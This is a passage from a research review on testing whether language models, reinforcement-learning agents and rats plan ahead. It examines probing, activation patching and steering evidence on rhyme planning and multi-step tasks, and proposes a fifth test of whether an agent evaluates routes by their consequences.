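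Some of the 13 cases are less convincing than the criteria suggest. In a sorting task, suppressing features for the token "1" made the model close a bracket instead of writing a comma. The "1" belonged after the comma, so anything that made the model close the bracket would also have removed the "1". Researchers could put the comma back and check whether the "1" still fails to appear. In another task, the procedure traced a plan for the "2" in a formula back to the word "find" in the opening instruction. The prompt apparently specified which number to find only after that word, so the activations there could not have contained a plan for that formula.

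### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen began with a much shorter plan. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" where that was correct, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

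The models had features for words like "accountant" at the point where they chose the article. Setting these features to zero made the models that had succeeded less likely to write "an", and strengthening them fivefold helped the models that had failed. The edits had almost no effect where the correct article was "a", which the models favor anyway. The researchers found similar features when a model had to choose between "there is" and "there are" before writing a number it had worked out. The article result might only reflect that "an accountant" is a fixed phrase, but that explanation is less plausible for the number task.

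In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 open models towards a different answer to a question, and the choice of article shifted to match in all of them, including models with only 1 billion parameters. This is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's figure of 14 billion, because that is the size at which models consistently succeed without help. Hanna and Ameisen also found working features for the planned word in smaller models that often failed.

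### Rhyme information that the model doesn't use

A model can also store information about the coming rhyme in a place that has little effect on the line it writes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this in 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the rhyme each model went on to write. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, this advantage grew from 0.11 for the smallest model to 0.38 for the largest.

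They then used activation patching to replace the activations at one token with those from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched all layers at that token.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
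| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model responded much to the line break. Up to about layer 30 it relied on the last word of the first line, and after that on the line break. Patching five attention heads that carry information between these two positions produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer.

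Patching the line break switched the other 13 models to the new rhyme at most 7% of the time, even when the probe signal there was strong. This is the clearest demonstration in language models that a probe can find information the model hardly uses. However, the patching results come from only five pairs of poems, and a failed patch doesn't prove that the model ignores the line break. The last word still indicated the old rhyme, which may have outweighed the patch. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that the information at Gemma's line break might have an effect only when researchers insert it, which is the dormant-pathway problem again.

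A successful patch at the last word of the first line is weaker evidence of planning, because it changes the model's representation of the word it has to rhyme with. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line, using that representation, would respond in the same way. Evidence of planning has to come from the words between the end of the first line and the rhyme.

### Do the words in between lead to the rhyme?

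Maar and colleagues steered each model towards another rhyme at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Their steering vector is an average difference between two sets of lines. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, they used

$$s=1.5\,(\bar g_{\text{pain}}-\bar g_{\text{sick}})$$

where each $\bar g$ is the average of the activations over 85 first lines with that rhyme.

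To test whether the second line led up to its rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. If the model had written the line to lead up to "trick", then "And stood for years, enduring every" should be enough for it to produce "trick" or a word that rhymes with it more often than chance. All the models passed this test. When the researchers had steered the original line towards a new rhyme, the remaining words made the new rhyme more likely by nearly as much. A shared topic between the two lines can't easily explain this, because the steering changed the rhyme but not the first line.

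Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets. Steering their larger models changed the rhyme about 40% of the time and altered the words before it, but those words didn't make the new rhyme any easier to complete. Their test may have been too insensitive, though, because they kept steering while the model supplied the missing word, which could hide any help from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues' test better isolates the effect of those words.

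The disagreement may also be partly about how far ahead the models prepare words. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the planned rhyme to the second line and matter mostly near the end of that line. Hanna and Ameisen found that some features for a word such as "night" become active just before a phrase like "in the night". Most likely, these models often prepare the last few words of a line but seldom the whole line.

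### How the planned word does on the four tests

The rhyme probes pass the prediction test only in a weak sense. They predict the word that the model goes on to write, but the first line already narrows the choice. If that line ends in "fright", "night" is a good guess. An observation baseline trained on the last word of the first line would show how much the probes predict beyond such guesses. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, both "rabbit" and "habit" are present, so a decoded word may also be a candidate that the model doesn't choose.

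Swapping the planned word comes close to a goal shift test inside the network. The "green" injections are a good example, because the model wrote a sensible line towards "green" even though the first line still set up a different rhyme.

The evidence that models need the planned word is weaker in the poems than in the article task. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model could still finish the couplet with "habit", so it had a backup. In the article task, removing the features for "accountant" made the correct article less likely.

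Reading is the best-supported of the four tests. A model that writes "like" because the line will end in "rabbit" must be using "rabbit" before writing it. In Gemma-2-9B, the two attention heads probably read the planned word. In four example couplets, giving these heads the activations they would have had under steering, without steering the model itself, reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the next token.

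### A destination is not a route

These researchers almost always decoded one later word, such as "rabbit". They didn't decode the words leading up to it ("like", "a" and "starving") in order before the model wrote them. The equivalent in the ring maze would be finding the target in the agent's activations but not the corridor it intends to take.

A cached policy that takes its goal as an input could produce the same results by choosing, at each step, a likely next word given the text so far and the ending it has to reach. The maze-solving network in Mini and colleagues' experiments raised the same difficulty. Claude 3.5 Haiku goes further by producing its own goal, since "rabbit" isn't in the prompt. But nobody has shown that it compared "rabbit" with "habit" by working out what line each would lead to.

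To find a route to the last word, researchers would have to keep that word the same. Suppose a model ends some second lines with a comparison, as in "like a starving rabbit", and others with an action, as in "and chased away the rabbit". If a probe at the line break can predict which construction will follow, even for new poems with similar first lines, it has decoded more than the last word. Researchers could then implant the other construction, and the model should use it and still end with "rabbit". Editing a middle step should also change the words that come before that step.

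Researchers would have to use different poems, because when a model writes several continuations of the same poem, its activations at the line break are identical each time. The continuations differ because of random sampling after that point.

### Tasks that need several steps

Recent work on longer tasks supplies parts of this evidence. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes one step at a time, reasoning in writing before each move. Their probes decoded sequences of several future actions, which are routes in the sense used here. The model's activations carried more information about later moves before the written reasoning, and more about the next move after it.

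Those are probe results, so they are evidence about prediction, not use. The mazes would suit the other tests well. Swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to the agent's performance, so researchers could decode its route in both versions and check whether the decoded route changes with the swap. They could also use the agent's mistakes. When a maze contained a key that opened nothing, 75% of the agent's wasteful moves went towards the key. If the route decoded beforehand included that detour, it would reflect what the agent was about to do and not just the best path.

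Other studies suggest that information about later steps fades quickly in some tasks. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's activations before its first output retained information about later steps in path-finding tasks but lost it quickly in grammar tasks. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) reports that replacing an agent's plan for a household task with another affected its activations about four times as much at the first action as at the second. Neither result shows whether the agent was following the route.

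In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models while they reasoned in writing and concluded that the models look only a short way ahead. When a model counted digits to find out whether a total was odd or even, the probe's accuracy was near chance until the last digit, then exceeded 90%. The experiment shows that the model hadn't worked out the result in advance, but not that it had no plan, since a person counting digits has a plan from the beginning and doesn't know the answer until the end.

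The best evidence for intermediate steps comes from *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026). The researchers gave models a list of connections forming a star, with several equally long branches from a central point. Without writing any reasoning, the model had to name the first point on the branch that ended at a given target. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace connections through several points to do better than guessing.

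A small transformer trained only on this task did clearly better than chance on branches of three steps. GPT-4o did so on five steps after training on the task, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, did so on seven with only examples in its prompt. Models trained on five steps could handle up to eight. When allowed to write out the steps, models learned to solve twenty-step graphs after very little training. If this limit holds for other tasks, models would have to write longer plans down, where people can read them.

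When the small transformer succeeded with at least three branches, its attention concentrated on the path between the target and the centre. When it failed, its attention was spread almost evenly over the branches. When the larger models failed on branches longer than those they had trained on, they usually output a point further along the correct branch. They had apparently traced the path back from the target and stopped too early. This error is hard to explain if they represented only the destination.

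The attention patterns are only correlational evidence, so testing whether the model uses a middle step still requires an intervention. Researchers could replace the activations that represent a middle point with those for a point on another branch, without changing the target in the prompt. If the model traces its route through that middle point, it should then output the first point on the other branch.

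## Could a system pass the tests without planning, or plan and fail them?

The four tests check whether an agent has a route and acts on it. Here, a route counts as a plan only if the agent also evaluates it by its predicted consequences, which none of the tests checks directly. An agent could therefore pass them with a route it never evaluated. Another agent could evaluate a route, find it worse than an alternative and do something else. Its decoded route would then not predict its behaviour.

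### An agent that follows a script

An agent that acts on a route without evaluating it is easy to design for the ring maze. The agent has a table with 240 entries, one for each combination of start and target. Each entry stores a complete list of moves, such as "up, up, up, up, right", rather than the single direction stored by the cached policy described earlier. At the start of a trip, one part of the agent copies the matching list into its memory, and another part reads the list and carries out the moves in order.

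Researchers can predict every move of the trip from the list. If the target moves before the trip begins, the agent copies a different list from its table and follows that. If researchers erase the list, the agent stops. If they replace it with the list for the long corridor, the agent takes the long corridor. The agent passes all four tests, but it never predicts where a list will lead and never considers going the other way. Whoever filled in the table may have compared the two directions for each entry, but that happened before the trip, and the definition excludes such background planning.

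Adding a wall would show that this agent doesn't plan, because it would walk into any wall that its table doesn't cover. A larger table would fix that, and it would need only 3,600 entries to cover every start and target with either no wall or one wall on any of the other 14 squares. No table could cover Sokoban, but a network trained to copy a planner's routes might produce good routes for new levels without evaluating any of them itself. Leela's training was a little like this, since its policy output learned to reproduce the results of an external search.

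The agent is less likely to pass a test that edits a distant step. Suppose researchers delete the last move from its list. An agent that uses its whole route should notice that the route no longer reaches the target, but this one goes up four squares and stops. Its designer could help it pass by adding a rule that rejects any list that doesn't end at the target and copies the list for the other direction instead. But to apply that rule, the agent would have to work out where a list leads. This is a simple way of evaluating a route by its consequences, so the agent would then be a basic planner.

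### Do values along a path make a plan?

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the path channels of their Sokoban network behave partly like a Q function, which estimates the future reward an agent will get if it takes a given action in a given situation. On this view, the activity that spreads from targets and obstacles carries information about reward, and competition between routes usually selects the more valuable one.

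The path channels only partly resemble a Q function. A Q function would give lower values to longer routes, but the path channels don't seem to include the penalty for each step. The researchers suspect that the network's separate reward estimate counts the active squares in these channels, which would let it account for the penalty. The competition between routes is also biased. In one level with two equally good routes, the weights favoured "down" over "right".

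The comparison matters because an observer can decode a route from a set of values even if the agent represents no sequence of moves. In the ring maze, suppose an agent stores a value for each square,

$$V(x)=0.9^{\,d(x)}$$

where $d(x)$ is the number of steps from square $x$ to the target. From the bottom left corner, the square above has a value of $0.9^4\approx0.66$ and the square to the right has a value of $0.9^6\approx0.53$, so the agent goes up. An observer who keeps following the higher value gets "up, up, up, up, right". The agent, however, only ever compares the squares next to it, and it is the observer who puts the steps together.

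Whether the agent is planning depends on where the values come from. If it learned them over many trips to the same target, it has a cached policy in a different form. But it could also compute them afresh before each trip by spreading them outward from the target:

$$V_{k+1}(x)=0.9\,\max_{y}V_k(y)$$

Here $k$ counts rounds of computation, and $y$ ranges over the open squares next to $x$. The target's value stays at 1, and every other square starts at 0. After four rounds, the square above the agent has a positive value and the square to its right is still at 0, so the agent can choose between them. If a new wall blocks the left corridor, the values spread round the other way.

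This agent evaluates its actions by their consequences, and it would count as planning under Mattar and Lengyel's looser definition. Under the definition used here it is borderline, because the values only imply the sequence of actions. An agent that merely moves toward higher learned values is not planning under either definition.

Timing could help distinguish a route from a map of values. A map already contains a good direction for an agent or box moved somewhere unexpected, because it gives every square a value, while a route covers only the squares along it. Researchers could move a box in the Sokoban network to a square off its planned route and count the ticks before a direction appears there. A delay that grows with the distance from the old route would suggest that the network has to extend a path to the box.

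### When a planner's route predicts the wrong move

Planning often involves considering a route and rejecting it. A planner in the ring maze might trace the long corridor first, find that it takes eleven steps, then trace the short one and choose that. An observer who decodes its activity during the first trace will get the route it rejects. If the agent considers the two routes in random order and the observer decodes only one per trip, the decoded route will match the agent's choice half the time, which is no better than chance.

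*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, by Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, describes an agent in which researchers can observe this directly. The agent is a recurrent network of 100 units that moves through four-by-four mazes whose edges wrap round, so it can leave on one side and re-enter on the other. In each 20-second episode, it first searches for a hidden reward. Each time it reaches the reward, it reappears at a random square and has to find its way back.

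At each step, the network can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds of the episode, or run a rollout, which takes 120. In a rollout, it samples an action from its policy and uses its learned model of the maze to predict where that action would lead. It repeats this until the predicted path reaches the reward or it has sampled eight actions. The network then receives the sampled actions as extra input, along with a signal for whether they reached the reward.

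The researchers built in the ability to run rollouts, but the network had to learn when to run them and how to use the results. After training, about 30% of its steps were rollouts. Its weights no longer changed during testing, and most test mazes were new to it because it had trained on about 3% of the roughly 270 million possible combinations of maze and reward location.

The researchers forced the network to run a set number of rollouts before its first trip back to the reward, and it needed fewer steps as that number rose to 15. The improvement was much smaller when the network ran the rollouts but didn't receive their results, so it benefited from the content of the imagined routes and not just from extra time to compute.

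To find out how a rollout changes the next move, the researchers sampled rollouts from a single maze, position and internal state until they had one that reached the reward and one that didn't. After the successful rollout, the network was more likely to take the first action it had imagined, and after the failed one it was less likely to.

A simple prediction test could miss this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network would take the imagined first action 50% of the time without a rollout, 80% after a successful rollout and 20% after a failed one. If half the rollouts succeed, the imagined action matches the network's choice 50% of the time overall, the same as if rollouts did nothing. Researchers should therefore score routes that reach the goal separately from routes that don't.

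### Do successful replays change what a rat does?

Jensen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Widloski and Foster's recordings from the arena with movable barriers. They counted a replay as successful if it reached the home well without crossing a barrier. Over 37 sessions, the rat's next step on trips home matched the replay's first step more often when the replay was successful than when it was unsuccessful. On trips to a randomly chosen well, whose location the rat didn't know, there was no significant difference.

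The result fits the model, but it would also arise if the rat had already decided to run home, since that intention could produce both the replay and the run. The researchers could rule this out in the network by sampling different rollouts from one internal state, which nobody can do with a rat.

The researchers tried to avoid the problem by looking at pauses that contained at least three replays. If each replay improves the rat's policy, later replays should reach home more often, even though the rat hasn't moved in between. The third replay reached home more often than the first ($p=0.009$), but the evidence that the second did was weaker ($p=0.068$). However, if rats tend to stop replaying after a success, pauses with three replays will mostly have begun with failures, and success will seem to increase. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain much, because the rats had to wait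 5 to 15 seconds before the next reward became available and had little reason to stop early.

The evidence that rats plan as the model does is therefore suggestive, and some of it conflicts with the model. If replaying a place that no longer gives a reward makes a rat less likely to go there, Gillespie et al.'s rats should have avoided the previous goal after replaying it, but they didn't. The model is more useful for showing that a planner's decoded routes can poorly predict its next move than for establishing that rats plan this way.

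### Replay that improves later choices

Replay can also improve an agent's behaviour without guiding its next choice. *Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection* (Ehsani and Cheng, 2026) simulates both replay that guides the next choice and replay that does not, using one network of spiking neurons. The network's place cells connect to a ring of action cells, each representing a direction of movement. "Preplay" here means activity that runs ahead of the agent along a path it knows, not the disputed sequences from places a rat has never seen.

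Suppose the simulated agent has learned an indirect path across an open arena. As it travels, activity spreads to place cells further along the path, and these activate the action cells for upcoming turns. The agent then moves in roughly the average of its current and upcoming directions. If it is going north and the path will soon turn east, the average of the two directions is

$$\frac{(0,1)+(1,0)}{2}=(0.5,\,0.5)$$

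which points north-east, so the agent cuts the corner. Over repeated trips, learning turns this into a new, shorter path.

The decoded route in this model affects the agent's next movement, yet the agent leaves the route to take a shortcut. It does so without evaluating anything, because the average is the same whether or not the shortcut is open. In the ring maze, the same process would steer the agent into the central wall as it approached a corner. Downstream cells can therefore read a route, and the route can even improve behaviour, in a system that doesn't compare paths.

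In the model, offline replay happens during rest, when the network receives random input instead of information about its surroundings. This input sets off bursts of activity that often follow the learned path. The bursts change the connections from place cells to action cells, and the next trip is shorter. Replay helped most after a moderate number of successful trips. After too few, the path was too weakly stored for replay to strengthen it, and after many, there was little left to improve.

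Some of the simulated replay wandered around the learned path. It still made the agent better at reaching the goal from new starting points, because it spread useful directions to neighbouring places. These sequences bore little resemblance to the agent's next trip, so an observer who compared the two might wrongly conclude that the sequences had no function.

The model has limits as evidence about rats. Ehsani and Cheng built the map of the arena into the network, and they acknowledge that storing directions in the connections from place cells is restrictive with several goals. But this type of learning is close to the role that *Awake replay* favors for replay in rodents. Momennejad and colleagues found signs of offline replay in people too, but their brain scanner was too slow to show whether it involved rapid sequences like those in rats.

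The timing of an intervention therefore matters. If replay only trains the agent, blocking it during rest should make later trips worse, but blocking it just before a choice should not affect that choice. With an artificial agent, researchers can also freeze the weights during rest. If the benefit of replay disappears, the agent was using replay to learn. If the benefit survives, the agent probably carried something forward in its activations, which could include a plan.

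### Do planning agents give themselves away?

One way to check the tests is to apply them to agents whose method is already known. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) did this for the prediction test in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, training four kinds of agent on Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned model of the game. MuZero uses a hand-designed tree search, while Thinker learns how to use its model. The third agent was a DRC, the type of network in which researchers have since found path channels. The fourth, IMPALA, was a feedforward network with no world model, which they classed as non-planning.

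For each agent, the researchers trained separate networks to predict the next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. The baseline network received the board and the agent's current action. Another network also received part of the agent's internal computation. For MuZero, this was the line of play its search had visited most, and adding it raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%.

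MuZero searches again before each move, so it can abandon the line it currently favours. This is one reason even a real plan may not predict all five actions. For Thinker, the researchers couldn't tell in advance which imagined line the agent would follow, so they gave the predictor all of them, along with the agent's summary of its search. The improvement was similar. Rejected lines therefore need not invalidate the prediction test if the observer can see every line and how the agent rated it.

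The DRC and IMPALA results cast more doubt on the test. Internal activations moderately improved predictions for both agents, even though only the DRC was expected to plan. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The second explanation seems more likely for IMPALA. If so, a moderate improvement over an observation baseline is not good evidence of planning.

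This comparison calls for caution. "Non-planning" describes how IMPALA agents are built and how they usually behave, but nobody had checked whether this one represented routes internally. It could have, given Bush and colleagues' preliminary success in steering a feedforward network. The DRC had also trained for only 25 million steps, a tenth as many as Bush and colleagues' DRC. The predictors were much larger than the linear probes used in later work, so they could do more of the computation themselves.

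A second result is harder to explain. The researchers painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The DRC's activations didn't help, although a map of the agent's future path should be very useful for this. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agents ignored the blue square because it had no effect on their reward. But the predictor also received the board as input, so it didn't need the activations to locate the blue square. It may have failed because it compressed the board and the activations separately before combining them, which could have lost the information about which squares matched.

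They also ran the DRC and IMPALA agents forward in a learned copy of the game. This predicted the agents' actions even better than MuZero's plan predicted MuZero's actions. The same method would work for an agent with no plan, so high predictability depends as much on the observer's tools as on the agent.

### A forager whose future position disappears

A similar problem arises when behaviour looks planned and the agent's future can also be decoded. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, put recurrent agents without a world model in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agents could see only a small area around them and had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Each new landscape had a different layout.

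The agents first explored in widening loops, then returned to food patches fairly directly. To see how they chose among patches, the researchers fitted a statistical model to decisions made 50 steps before the agent ate. The agents tended to return to patches they had visited more recently, where they had seen more prey, met fewer predators and eaten less often. A planner would weigh these features, but a cached policy with a good memory could learn to do so too.

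Linear decoders could also recover an agent's position relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into both the past and the future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as evidence of memory and planning, but the evidence for planning is weak because they compared the decoder only with a baseline derived from how far the agent moves on average. An agent often stays near a food patch or sleeps in one place, so one can predict a good deal about where it will be 50 steps later from its current position alone. A stronger baseline would use the agent's true position and its recent movements.

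In their most informative experiment, the researchers removed a training objective that taught the network to output its own position. Without it, decoding fell to chance, but the agents' movement patterns changed little, and performance dropped only in large landscapes. The structured foraging therefore didn't depend on a future position that a linear decoder could read. The network may still have stored position in a more complicated form, but researchers relying on decoding alone could have credited the wrong representation for the agents' behaviour.

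Analysing behaviour and activity together is still valuable here because it shows that signs of planning can persist in one after they have disappeared from the other.

### A fifth test

The script-following agent shows that the four tests need a fifth, for whether the agent compares its route with an alternative by their predicted outcomes and acts on the comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts that every search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of how actions change them, a way to pick which states to explore next, and a value function that chooses among the resulting plans. An agent can pass the four tests without a value function.

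The fifth test shouldn't require researchers to decode two routes at the same moment. Jensen and colleagues think their network mostly uses each rollout to adjust its policy before sampling another, though they didn't test whether it can remember several. Such an agent never has to compare two complete routes with each other, and comparing each one with what it would otherwise have done should be enough to pass the test.

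A version for the ring maze could use tolls. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for every step or pause. Some squares carry a toll of 8 points. The target is at the top, so the short corridor takes five steps and the long one eleven. The table shows the total for each corridor and the choices of two agents, one that compares the totals and one that leaves its usual short route if it has a toll.

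| Where the tolls are | Short corridor | Long corridor | Compares totals | Avoids a toll on its usual route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 5 | −1 | Short | Short |
| Short corridor | −3 | −1 | Long | Long |
| Long corridor | 5 | −9 | Short | Short |
| Both corridors | −3 | −9 | Short | Long |

Only the last row separates them, because the short corridor is bad there but the alternative is worse, and an agent has to take both into account to choose correctly. Researchers should use toll sizes and positions that the agent hasn't trained on, because a large enough lookup table could contain the right answer to all four rows.

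Behaviour alone can't settle the matter, so the researchers should then look for a predicted total attached to each route and make two kinds of edit with the board unchanged. First, they replace a route that avoids tolls with one that crosses a toll. If the agent evaluates its routes, the predicted total should fall. Next, they leave the routes alone and edit the totals. With no tolls on the board, lowering the short corridor's total from 5 to 1 shouldn't change the agent's choice, because 1 is still better than the long corridor's −1. Lowering it to −3 should send the agent down the long corridor, and lowering both original totals by 8 should send it back to the short one.

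The script-following agent would fail because no predicted total connects its list to its choice. An agent that uses its route only to estimate reward would respond to the implanted route, but changing the estimate wouldn't alter its actions. The experiment would be simple to run on Jensen and colleagues' network. The network's successful and failed rollouts usually contained different actions, so researchers could keep the imagined actions the same and reverse only the signal for whether those actions reached the reward.

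In chess, researchers could start with Cruz's positions that have two promising lines, but they would have to measure each move's score before the output step turns the scores into probabilities, since raising one probability lowers the others. Sokoban allows a cleaner test. The DRC usually settles on whichever route connects first, so researchers should build levels in which a box has two routes to its target that take equally long to connect. In one version of each level, pushing the box along the first route traps a second box. In the other, the second box starts one square from its original position, and both routes are safe.

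A network that evaluates the consequences of its routes should avoid the first route only when it would trap the second box. The researchers should include mirrored copies of every level because the network's competition between directions is biased. They should also check that both routes appear in the path channels before one wins. If the network takes the harmful route as often as the harmless one, its search probably checks only whether a box can reach a target.
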